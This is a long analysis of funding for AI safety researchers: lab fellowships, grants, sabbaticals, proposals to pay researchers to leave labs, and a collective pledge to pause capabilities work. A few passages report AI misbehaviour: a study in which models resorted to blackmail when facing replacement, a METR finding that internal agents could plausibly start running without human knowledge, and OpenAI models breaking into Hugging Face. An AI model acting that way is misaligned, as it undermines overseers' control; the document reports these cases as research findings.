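Yearly rates make short programmes look better paid than they are, though. A researcher who leaves a lab for OpenAI's fellowship and spends the rest of the year looking for work receives $80,850 for the year, which is 9% of the lab package and 48% of the professor's salary. For a postdoc on $62,000, the same fellowship is a large raise, even with some months of unemployment afterwards. The stipends are therefore much more attractive to people at universities than to people at labs.

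### What the stipend doesn't solve

None of the fellowships guarantees a job afterwards. MATS offers the most security, since more than 80% of fellows who apply for its extension get one. When the extension ends, they have to find an employer or another grant. EA Funds argues that the field has many programmes that train people but too few organisations that can hire them. If that is right, many fellows who want a steady salary will end up applying to the labs.

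Some applicants can't wait for a grant. EA Funds says that people who don't get funding in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a steady job. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks. That is a long wait for someone who has already resigned, even though it is quick for a funder.

Fellows don't get the labs' best models. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its public models but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public services. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a compute budget of $15,000 a month pays for about eight GPUs running continuously. That is about twice what a typical academic AI researcher can use, but a researcher who has trained frontier models would find it very small.

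Visa rules exclude many others. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work full-time in the US, UK or Canada. According to Exame, OpenAI accepts people who have permission to work on student or exchange-visitor visas and considers other cases individually. A lab employee on an H-1B visa would be one of those other cases. MATS helps foreigners get J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley, but it can't help with visas for its London office. Constellation also helps its fellows with visas. Coefficient Giving funds people in any country, but its grants don't give recipients the right to stay there.

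Health insurance and pensions get less attention. Anthropic offers fellows benefits that vary by country, and none of the programmes advertises a pension. This may not matter to a single 25-year-old, but a researcher who has to buy the average American family health plan, at roughly $2,300 a month, would spend more than a third of the MATS stipend on it.

### Programmes for newcomers and for people leaving labs

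Anthropic's programme is open to people without a PhD, publications or machine learning experience. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), from USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, pitched it to students about to graduate. MATS and Astra also welcome people who have never worked on AI safety. Someone who has spent five years at a lab could apply to any of the three but might know more than their mentor.

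OpenAI's fellowship is somewhere in between. It is open to people from several fields, including cybersecurity and social science, and the company prioritizes research ability over credentials. But a senior researcher would still have a mentor and a 21-week deadline.

Coefficient Giving's grants are a better fit. Its examples of people it would fund include a former senior machine-learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study and explore careers in reducing AI risk, and a professor who wants a one-year sabbatical to work on AI safety or governance. The application is also short, since the proposal is limited to 250 words.

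However, Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, so it may turn down someone with $3 million in vested shares. It also asks grantees to report other income and may reduce the grant, which matters to a former lab employee who plans to consult. People who left a lab before many of their shares vested, or who have heavy family costs, are most likely to benefit.

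The Transformative AI Fund would suit a researcher with an idea for a new organisation. It began with only about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, though it is trying to raise more. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants from 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, which would cover a lab engineer's household bills for a few months.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* is something between a fellowship and a startup incubator. An earlier round paid $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on tools that help people reason and coordinate, with possible support afterwards for starting an organisation. The top of that range is equivalent to about $217,000 a year, more than either lab pays its fellows.

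### What past fellows did next

More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time, according to Anthropic. If that rate held for all 200, Anthropic would have gained at least 70 employees. By comparison, Miles Brundage's AVERI was trying to raise enough money for 14 employees.

In an advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received job offers. The July advert gave a range of 25–50%, depending on the cohort. Anthropic also reported that over 80% of fellows in one early cohort produced papers, while its latest figure for all fellows is over 65%. The latest figure may be lower because some newer fellows haven't had time to publish.

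Not all of these fellows work on safety. The July advert also offered places in reinforcement learning and in making AI systems run faster. Anthropic distinguishes safety and security fellows from those on "capabilities-focused projects". The company says the fellows it hired went to work on AI safety, but a researcher who wants to avoid capabilities research would need to check which kind of place is on offer.

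The nonprofits' alumni mostly stay in the field. Of the MATS alumni who finished before 2026, 75% work in AI safety or security, according to MATS, and 10% of alumni have co-founded still-active startups in the field. Over 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time safety jobs, some of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Astra also led to one of the best-known independent projects. Eli Lifland first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo there on the scenario that became *AI 2027*, and then co-founded the AI Futures Project.

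MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and found that 49% were working on AI alignment or control for an employer, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% (one person out of 72) worked on capabilities. People on labs' safety teams generally counted themselves in the first group, so these figures don't show how many alumni joined labs. Two more people working on capabilities responded after MATS had compiled its results. According to MATS, two of the three capabilities workers described their work as pretraining at Anthropic, which one of them combined with alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model.

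In the survey, 78% of respondents said they worked on alignment, but only 46% of alumni responded. If none of the roughly 85 others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a broader count, based on looking up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. It found that around 80% were still in AI safety, though this result is preliminary and relies partly on the compiler's own judgement of what counts as AI safety. The compiler separately estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards, which was probably useful training for some and a sign that others couldn't find a job.

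Coefficient Giving profiles four past grantees, including a former Microsoft software engineer now at the UK's AI Security Institute and a startup founder now at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. None of the four came from a frontier lab or ended up at one. These cases show that a modest grant can pay for a complete change of career, though a funder picks its successes for its website. The startup founder estimated that the change would have taken several months longer without the grant.

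Money is only part of the difficulty for people who continue independently. One MATS graduate tried living on short grants and found it too stressful, and another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". About 30% of those surveyed said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. But the survey didn't include people who couldn't afford to attend, so this figure doesn't show that stipends are unimportant.

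### Can a researcher be independent of a lab that pays them?

Lab fellowships provide little access to unreleased models, which only labs have, or to the amount of computing power that few others can afford. Those would be the best reasons to take a lab's money. Astra fellows and technical fellows at MATS get about the same computing budget as fellows at OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs do offer close contact with their researchers, but some of those researchers also mentor through MATS.

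Outsiders have gained access to secret models through an established nonprofit, METR, rather than through fellowships. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without any human knowing. The companies probably did not welcome that finding, so outsiders with access can still criticise them. But labs want to benefit from METR's reputation, and a single researcher on a stipend could not have negotiated the same terms.

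Critics worry that lab fellowships are really a recruiting tool, and that fellows who hope for a job will avoid embarrassing the company. In its advert, Anthropic seeks applicants who would be interested in working there. A 35% chance of a $900,000 annual package is worth $315,000 a year on average, nearly five times the whole stipend. That prospect can affect which results a fellow emphasises, even if nobody threatens them.

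Anthropic's fellows have published some unflattering results, however. In one project, they tested 16 models from different companies in simulated offices where the models could send emails on their own. When faced with replacement, models from across the industry, including Anthropic's, resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. This is good evidence that fellows can report bad news about AI models, but weaker evidence that they could report bad news about a company's decisions, such as whether it follows its own safety rules. A mentor is unlikely to propose such a project if it would make their employer look bad.

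OpenAI's fellowship also raised the question of whether outsiders were replacing its own safety staff. The company announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI had disbanded a third, its mission alignment team, that February. Even excellent fellows can't do an internal team's work without access to internal systems, but the fellowship could still be a worthwhile addition to that work.

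Fellows also depend on the lab's relations with its staff. Constellation lists Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang as mentors through OpenAI's safety fellowship. OpenAI fired both within about a month of the fellowship's start, and any fellow working with them would have needed a new mentor. The other fellows probably became more careful about what they said to outsiders.

Pooling several companies' money can make a researcher less dependent on any one of them. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but when Meridian began to close in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association the four companies had founded, took over the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that received more than $5 million between them,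 including universities and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

Charitable funders are more independent, though some have ties to the labs too. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. A donor with shares in a lab has much less control over a grantee than an employer has over an employee, but someone planning to campaign against Anthropic might reasonably look for other funding as well.

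### Public posts that last longer

Governments have tried to keep AI researchers in universities with multi-year posts. In 2017 Canada gave C$125 million to a national AI strategy run by CIFAR, a research charity. Much of the money paid for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, renewable five-year awards for researchers linked to institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Within about four years CIFAR had named more than 100 chairs, roughly half of them recruits from abroad.

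The UK's Turing AI Fellowships began with £46 million of public money and last up to five years. In 2020, 15 researchers shared £20 million, or about £1.3 million each. That can pay for a research team and free the fellow from much of their teaching. The awards make a university post far more attractive, but fellows' salaries are still far below those at frontier labs.

Neither country seems to have published an evaluation showing how many of these people would otherwise have left. Counting those still in their posts isn't enough, because most older academics stay anyway. At the rates Akcigit and colleagues found for 2021, about 5 of every 100 academics over 40 would leave within five years, compared with 29 of every 100 younger ones, a group that includes students. A scheme that gave chairs to older professors could therefore keep 95% of them without having persuaded anyone to stay. A fairer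 test would compare chairholders with applicants of the same age who narrowly missed out.

A chair holder can also work for a company. Sanja Fidler has held a chair while leading an Nvidia research lab in Toronto. David Duvenaud, another Toronto chair holder, spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's alignment team and then went back to the university. Universities should want outcomes like this, and his return would have been harder without a secure, well-funded post at the university.

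### What long funding did for life scientists

The best evidence on long, flexible funding comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, had appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, lets them change direction, and phases out its support if it doesn't renew them. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health usually run three to five years, pay for a particular project and are hard to renew after a failure.

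The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. The economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than would be expected without Hughes funding, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they moved into new topics more often. We would expect more hits and more failures from people who felt free to take risks.

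The study can't show which feature of the funding mattered. The Hughes scientists also had more money and prestige, and the institute may have spotted promise that didn't show in their records. But the increase in flops is hard to explain by better selection alone.

The finding about risk probably carries over to AI. A fellow who must produce a paper in four months or impress the next funder has good reason to pick a project that is sure to work. The study is a poor guide to retention, because it measured what scientists produced, not whether they stayed in universities. Its scientists were also established professors with their own laboratories, so it supports long grants for people with a strong record more than for newcomers. An AI research plan can be obsolete within a year, so the freedom to change direction during a five-year grant may matter more than the length of the grant.

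Long-term funding is expensive. Paying one experienced researcher $350,000 a year, plus $180,000 a year for computing, would cost $2.65 million over five years. The same money would cover the stipends and computing budgets of about 21 Anthropic fellows for four months each. If the aim is to bring new people into AI safety, the short fellowships are probably a better use of the money. But they would do very little for a senior researcher who is ready to leave a lab and wants to know what they will live on in two years.

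## Would paying researchers to take a sabbatical or quit work?

Several people have proposed paying researchers far more than fellowships do, guaranteeing them a job to return to, or getting staff at all the labs to stop work at the same time. Nobody seems to have tried any of these ideas on a large scale, so the case for them relies on arithmetic and evidence about other workers.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Who would pay | Cost | What counts as success |
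|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million each | 1,000 leading AI researchers spend three months on alignment | Donors | $1 billion, plus $100 million for a solution | They come to see alignment as an unsolved problem |
| Very high salaries | A few exceptional people, mostly from other fields, work on alignment for about a year | Donors, through a prestigious institution | About $5 million per person per year, or more | New and promising research |
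| Paid sabbatical | Lab staff do independent research, with a right to return | A lab, a donor or both | Up to $900,000 per person per year on the lab package used earlier | Good research, and for the lab, staff who come back |
| Conditional pledge | Staff at all the labs stop capabilities research together for some months | The researchers, in lost pay and risk | Little beyond running a website | Slower progress and pressure on governments |

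### A million dollars to change someone's mind

The $1 million plan began as an online comment, which *Convincing All Capability Researchers* expanded on in 2022. Donors would pay each of the world's 1,000 most respected AI researchers to work on alignment for three months, with a $100 million prize for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't fault. The post predicts that almost everyone would fail but describes this as an advantage, because researchers who had tried and failed would be more likely to tell colleagues that the problem was real.

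But people who fail to solve a problem don't always conclude that it is hard. Some readers predicted that many participants would think they had solved it, and that nobody could settle the argument. One proposed a panel of judges who would talk to participants throughout the three months and decide by majority vote. Another thought that a committed sceptic would conclude that alignment researchers worry about cases that never happen. That reader thought ten hours of conversation might persuade someone who had never thought much about the subject. At $1,000 an hour, those ten hours would cost 1% of the $1 million.

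The plan aims to persuade researchers that alignment is unsolved, but fewer of them need persuading now than in 2022. More than 1,100 lab employees have publicly asked for ways to slow AI development. Many worried researchers stay in their jobs anyway, so persuading others may not change what they do.

The $1 billion estimate needs updating too. The post assumed that only about 20 researchers earned too much to be tempted by $1 million. The table below shows a rough calculation for 2026, based on an invented mix of 1,000 researchers, all at labs and each with two years' worth of shares still to vest.

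| Group | People | Yearly package | Three months' pay, whole group | Unvested shares, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lab researchers | 700 | $900,000 | $158 million | $700 million |
| Senior researchers | 250 | $3 million | $188 million | $1.25 billion |
| Stars | 50 | $20 million | $250 million | $1.9 billion |
| Total | 1,000 | | About $600 million | $3.85 billion |

If the labs granted everyone leave and kept their unvested shares for them, $1 billion would still be enough to match their pay and add a bonus of about two-thirds of that pay. If the researchers had to resign, replacing their shares as well would bring the cost to about $4.4 billion. The labs' cooperation would therefore save far more than any likely cut to the payments. A flat $1 million would also be badly targeted, since it is more than four times what a typical lab researcher earns in three months but only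 a fifth of what a star earns in that time.

One reader suggested starting with the 50 most influential researchers, but they would probably also be the most expensive, costing $250 million for three months in this example. Another suggested trying the idea on one to five people at $500,000 each, which seems a more sensible first step.

Donors may soon be able to afford the larger versions. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings, presumably including Anthropic's. Stan also reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. The original $1 billion could instead pay for about 28 such grants.

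### Very high salaries for exceptional people

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes a fellowship to help alignment research succeed. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they would most like to work with, such as winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Each would be offered perhaps $5 million for a year. They would first attend a two-week retreat, and only those who showed real interest would continue. Twenty fellows would cost $100 million a year.

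Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, objects that geniuses from other fields can't be relied on to produce good alignment research. Many became famous in fields where people can quickly tell whether an answer is right. In alignment, they might not know where the real difficulties lie, and the funders couldn't tell good work from bad. Colbourn replies that nobody has tested this and somebody should. That is a good reason to invite a few people to a retreat, but a weak reason to spend $100 million.

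The case of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, suggests that money may not be the main obstacle. Readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and OpenAI then made him an offer. He took leave in 2022, worked with OpenAI for two years and then went back to teaching.

One reader of Colbourn's proposal, who had a master's degree from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000. A single $5 million salary would pay for 20 such people. Colbourn thought it was too late for newcomers to make a difference unless they were geniuses or already had original ideas. Many fellowship alumni have found safety jobs within a year or two of starting, which is some evidence against that view.

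Colbourn approached several funders privately, but none agreed even to a trial retreat. Colbourn suspects they were worried about doing harm. By 2024, Colbourn preferred campaigning for a worldwide pause in AI development.

### Sabbaticals with a job to return to

A sabbatical protects researchers from the largest loss in resigning, which is forfeiting their unvested shares. If the lab grants a year's leave and pauses vesting, someone with $6 million in unvested shares gives up a year of lab pay but can resume vesting when they return. Visa holders would still need permission to work for anyone else during the leave.

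The most careful evidence on sabbaticals comes from universities. In a study published in 2010, Oranit Davidson, Dov Eden and colleagues surveyed 129 academics before, during and after a sabbatical, along with 129 similar colleagues who stayed at work. Well-being rose among those on sabbatical and didn't change among the others. The study didn't measure how much research the academics produced or whether they stayed in their jobs.

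Universities commonly require professors to return for about a year after a sabbatical or repay their salary, so a high return rate among them is weak evidence that lab staff would return without such a rule. Professors who take leave to join AI labs are more tempted to stay away, and the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most of them not to return.

Evidence from companies is weaker still. Only 7% of US employers offered paid extended leave in 2023, up from 5% in 2019, according to a survey cited in Fortune (2024). HCAMag's *Give your employees a sabbatical. The ROI will surprise you* reports that companies with sabbaticals have lower staff turnover. But these companies may be better employers in other ways, and the leave often goes to people who were unlikely to quit. McDonald's, for example, gives eight paid weeks to staff with ten years' service. A better test would compare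 employees just before and just after they qualify. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many people return from company sabbaticals.

A University of Washington management researcher told Fortune (2026) that more companies now allow long leave to keep valued staff. The researcher and two colleagues had earlier interviewed 50 people who had taken sabbaticals. Some went back to their old jobs refreshed, while others used the time to change careers.

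Labs and donors would therefore want different things from a sabbatical. If 100 researchers each spend a year outside and 90 go back, the lab has kept most of its staff, while donors have paid for 100 researcher-years of independent work and gained ten lasting departures. Some of the 90 might have resigned for good if the lab had refused leave. Donors should welcome a right to return if they want more safety research, but be wary of funding one if they mainly want people to leave frontier AI.

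### What exists in late 2026

No frontier lab seems to have published a policy of paid leave for independent research. Meta has long given staff 30 days of paid leave after every five years of service, which is enough for a rest but not for a research project. In 2025 OpenAI closed for a week after staff had worked 80-hour weeks for months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI's Weeklong Shutdown Signals Strain in AI Talent Wars*. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time.

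Labs sometimes make individual arrangements for leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took about three months off in 2024 and came back. As a co-founder, he could probably get terms that an ordinary researcher couldn't.

The Anthropic Residency pays established technical leaders to do research at the company for six weeks to six months, which is the opposite of paying researchers to take time off or quit. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added the residency in November.

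There also doesn't seem to be a fund specifically for people leaving labs, though some can apply for general career grants. But there is a precedent for paying researchers to switch to alignment. In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants* with Eric Schmidt, a $10 million programme that offered $100,000 to $2 million to academics, nonprofits and individuals, including people who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI broke up the team behind it five months later, so a lab is a risky source of long-term funding.

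Some researchers who leave raise money themselves. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that two former Google researchers have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, for Sampura Research, a nonprofit that will combine human and AI judgement to catch misbehaving models. Psst, a nonprofit for worried tech workers, offers researchers confidential legal advice before they resign, but it doesn't replace their income.

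A quite modest fund could promise a year's pay of $300,000 to any lab researcher who resigned to do independent safety research. Funding 50 people a year would cost $15 million. Approving applicants before they resigned would be particularly useful, because they could then leave without first spending months looking for a grant.

### How much does a lab lose when someone leaves?

A lab can hire someone else or give the work to colleagues, so a departure usually removes less capabilities research than the person was doing. The following formula gives a rough estimate of the loss:

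**Work removed = N × T × (1 − p) × (1 − r)**

Here *N* is the number of researchers paid to leave, *T* is how long each is away, and *p* is the share who would have left anyway. The *replacement effect*, *r*, is the share of the lost work that the lab recovers.

Suppose a donor pays 100 researchers $900,000 each to stop capabilities research for 12 months. If 20% would have left anyway and the lab recovers 70% of the remaining lost work, the programme removes 100 × 12 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 288 researcher-months of work, or 24% of the 1,200 it paid for. The programme costs $90 million, or $312,500 per researcher-month removed.

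The result looks much better if the researchers do useful safety research during that time. The programme then provides up to 960 researcher-months of safety research, at about $94,000 each, no matter how many people the lab hires. Payments to leave are therefore easier to justify by the research they make possible than by the damage they do to a lab.

Nobody has measured the replacement effect, *r*, for frontier labs. Anthropic has been adding about 200 employees a month since the end of 2024, so it could replace the headcount of 100 departing employees in about two weeks, but not their skills. The effect is probably smaller for someone with rare knowledge. It should also be smaller when many people leave at once, because their colleagues can't absorb all the work.

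AI could change the result in either direction. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% continues unchanged when people leave, departures affect only the other 74%, and the 288 researcher-months in the example fall to 213. If Claude led 80%, the total would fall to 58.

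But Claude did this work under human supervision. If a researcher's AI agents stop working when the researcher leaves, the lab could lose as much as 4.1 days of work for each day the researcher would have worked, based on OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work per day of human labour. That loss seems unlikely to last, since colleagues can take over the agents and their computing power. As models need less supervision, each departure should matter less to a lab's progress, so a donor who wants to slow capabilities research by paying people to leave would have to act soon.

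### Who would take the money?

People already about to resign would be the first to accept an offer. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares. A fund that pays people like them may change very little. The fund could instead target people with large unvested grants, but they are the most expensive to compensate.

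Paying someone who was already leaving can still be useful. A researcher who would otherwise have joined a rival lab might do safety research instead, and one who planned to wait two years might leave now. To estimate how many applicants would have left anyway, a fund with more good applicants than money could choose among them by lottery and check a year later how many of those not chosen had also left.

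Large payments also attract people who mainly want the money. Colbourn would limit this by inviting people instead of taking applications, and by asking for a research plan before paying for a full year. That would screen out people with no interest in the subject, but a clever person can write a convincing plan for work they don't care about. Colbourn also worries that fellows might get used to being rich and go on to capabilities research. A lump sum could instead let them retire early.

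A standing offer to pay people who leave labs would also make lab jobs more attractive. A graduate could join for a year and then collect the payment. A fund could prevent this by paying only people hired before it announced the scheme, but this would exclude later recruits who had changed their minds.

Weak research is a more serious problem for some proposals than others. The $1 million plan assumes the results will be weak. A high-salary fellowship that produced weak research would have failed, and it might do harm if people took the work seriously because the fellows were famous. Colbourn would accept a lot of poor work to get a little excellent work. Paying lab staff who are already worried about AI carries less risk of weak research, since they at least know the systems and want to make them safer.

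High payments could also cause resentment. A fellow on $5 million would earn 25 times as much as a nonprofit researcher on $200,000, who might have to teach the fellow the subject. Colbourn proposes a separate fellowship so that the two wouldn't be on the same payroll. That would avoid raising everyone's salary, but people would still know what the fellows earned. Paying fellows $300,000 would cause much less resentment.

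The labs might object most of all. One reader of the $1 million plan warned that managers could threaten to fire anyone who accepted, because losing so many staff for three months would wreck their plans. Another suggested spreading the sabbaticals over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time. Later groups could then learn from earlier groups' failures. Colbourn would also pay employers, for example by giving a university $5 million if its professor received $10 million. Such a sum is unlikely to sway a frontier lab that grants far more than that in shares every week, but the lab might agree to sabbaticals that helped it keep valued staff.

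### Stopping together

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers pledge to stop capabilities research for a set number of months. The pledge would become binding only once a minimum number of employees at each frontier lab had signed it. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or go to work but do only safety research.

The proposal has two stages. The first is a survey of lab staff on which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. The second is a website that keeps signers' names secret until the pledge takes effect but shows how many people have signed at each lab, without naming the labs. Signers could then see when the target was close and prepare for it.

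Acting together lowers each person's risk because a lab can fire one researcher much more easily than 300. If a researcher with $6 million in unvested shares has a 90% chance of losing their job by stopping alone, but a 10% chance as one of 300, acting together cuts their expected loss from $5.4 million to $600,000. The replacement effect should also be smaller, and researchers would have less reason to fear that a rival lab would benefit.

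US law adds some protection. According to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an employer can't fire two or more workers for acting together over their working conditions, which counts as "concerted activity". They don't need an officially recognised union. A strike over the danger to humanity might not qualify, but one over whistleblower protections or the automation of researchers' own jobs could. Companies can still hire permanent replacements for strikers, and here too the law doesn't protect supervisors.

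The post argues that staff agreements could also avoid a problem executives face. The companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic might each refuse to build a kind of model that is harder to monitor, on condition that the others did the same. The post accepts that this may be on the edge of what is legal, especially if executives encouraged it.

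Some organising has already begun. In September the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, encouraged workers who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. NDTV Profit reports that Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union. Neither effort commits anyone to stop work.

Verifying identities is the hardest practical problem. The website must confirm that signers work at a lab without letting the lab find out, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leak would expose signers before enough others had signed to protect them. Signers would also need a way to withdraw, particularly if they changed jobs.

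Requiring enough signatures at every lab protects signers but makes the pledge less likely to take effect. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had a 70% chance of reaching its target, independently of the others, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 8%. With just OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it would be 34%. The odds might be better than this because success at one lab would probably encourage staff at others. But Chinese researchers could face pressure from their government as well as their employers.

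Any labs left out would have a chance to catch up. In November, Abu Baker (2026) suggested in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* a strike of two weeks to a month to press for an international pause, and argued that the US could slow down for a month without losing its lead to China. A reader compared test scores and estimated that the best Chinese model was about six months behind. A month-long strike therefore seems safe as far as the US lead is concerned, but a pause of six months or more would be much riskier.

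Visa holders would risk more than their colleagues by walking out, so organisers could encourage them to use approved leave or do safety research instead. A strike fund could cover lost salaries. Covering one month's pay for 500 researchers on $400,000 a year would cost about $17 million, far less than paying them to resign.

The effect on AI progress is hard to predict. A lab can't recruit and train hundreds of people in a month, but experiments already under way would continue, and researchers might catch up afterwards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its models for a time after the Hugging Face break-in, so pausing is at least practical.

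The July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a poor guide to how many researchers would stop work. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that so many could sign because the letter asked only for preparations, which even people who saw no need to slow down yet could support. Signing also carried little risk because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while stopping work against an employer's wishes would be much riskier.

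The pledge's author thinks it would be useful even if it failed, because failure would show that governments can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry. But companies could present a low count as proof that their staff aren't really worried. The survey avoids much of that danger. Its questions could cover whether people would stop for two weeks, for three months or not at all, and whether job security, lost shares or visa status would change their answer.
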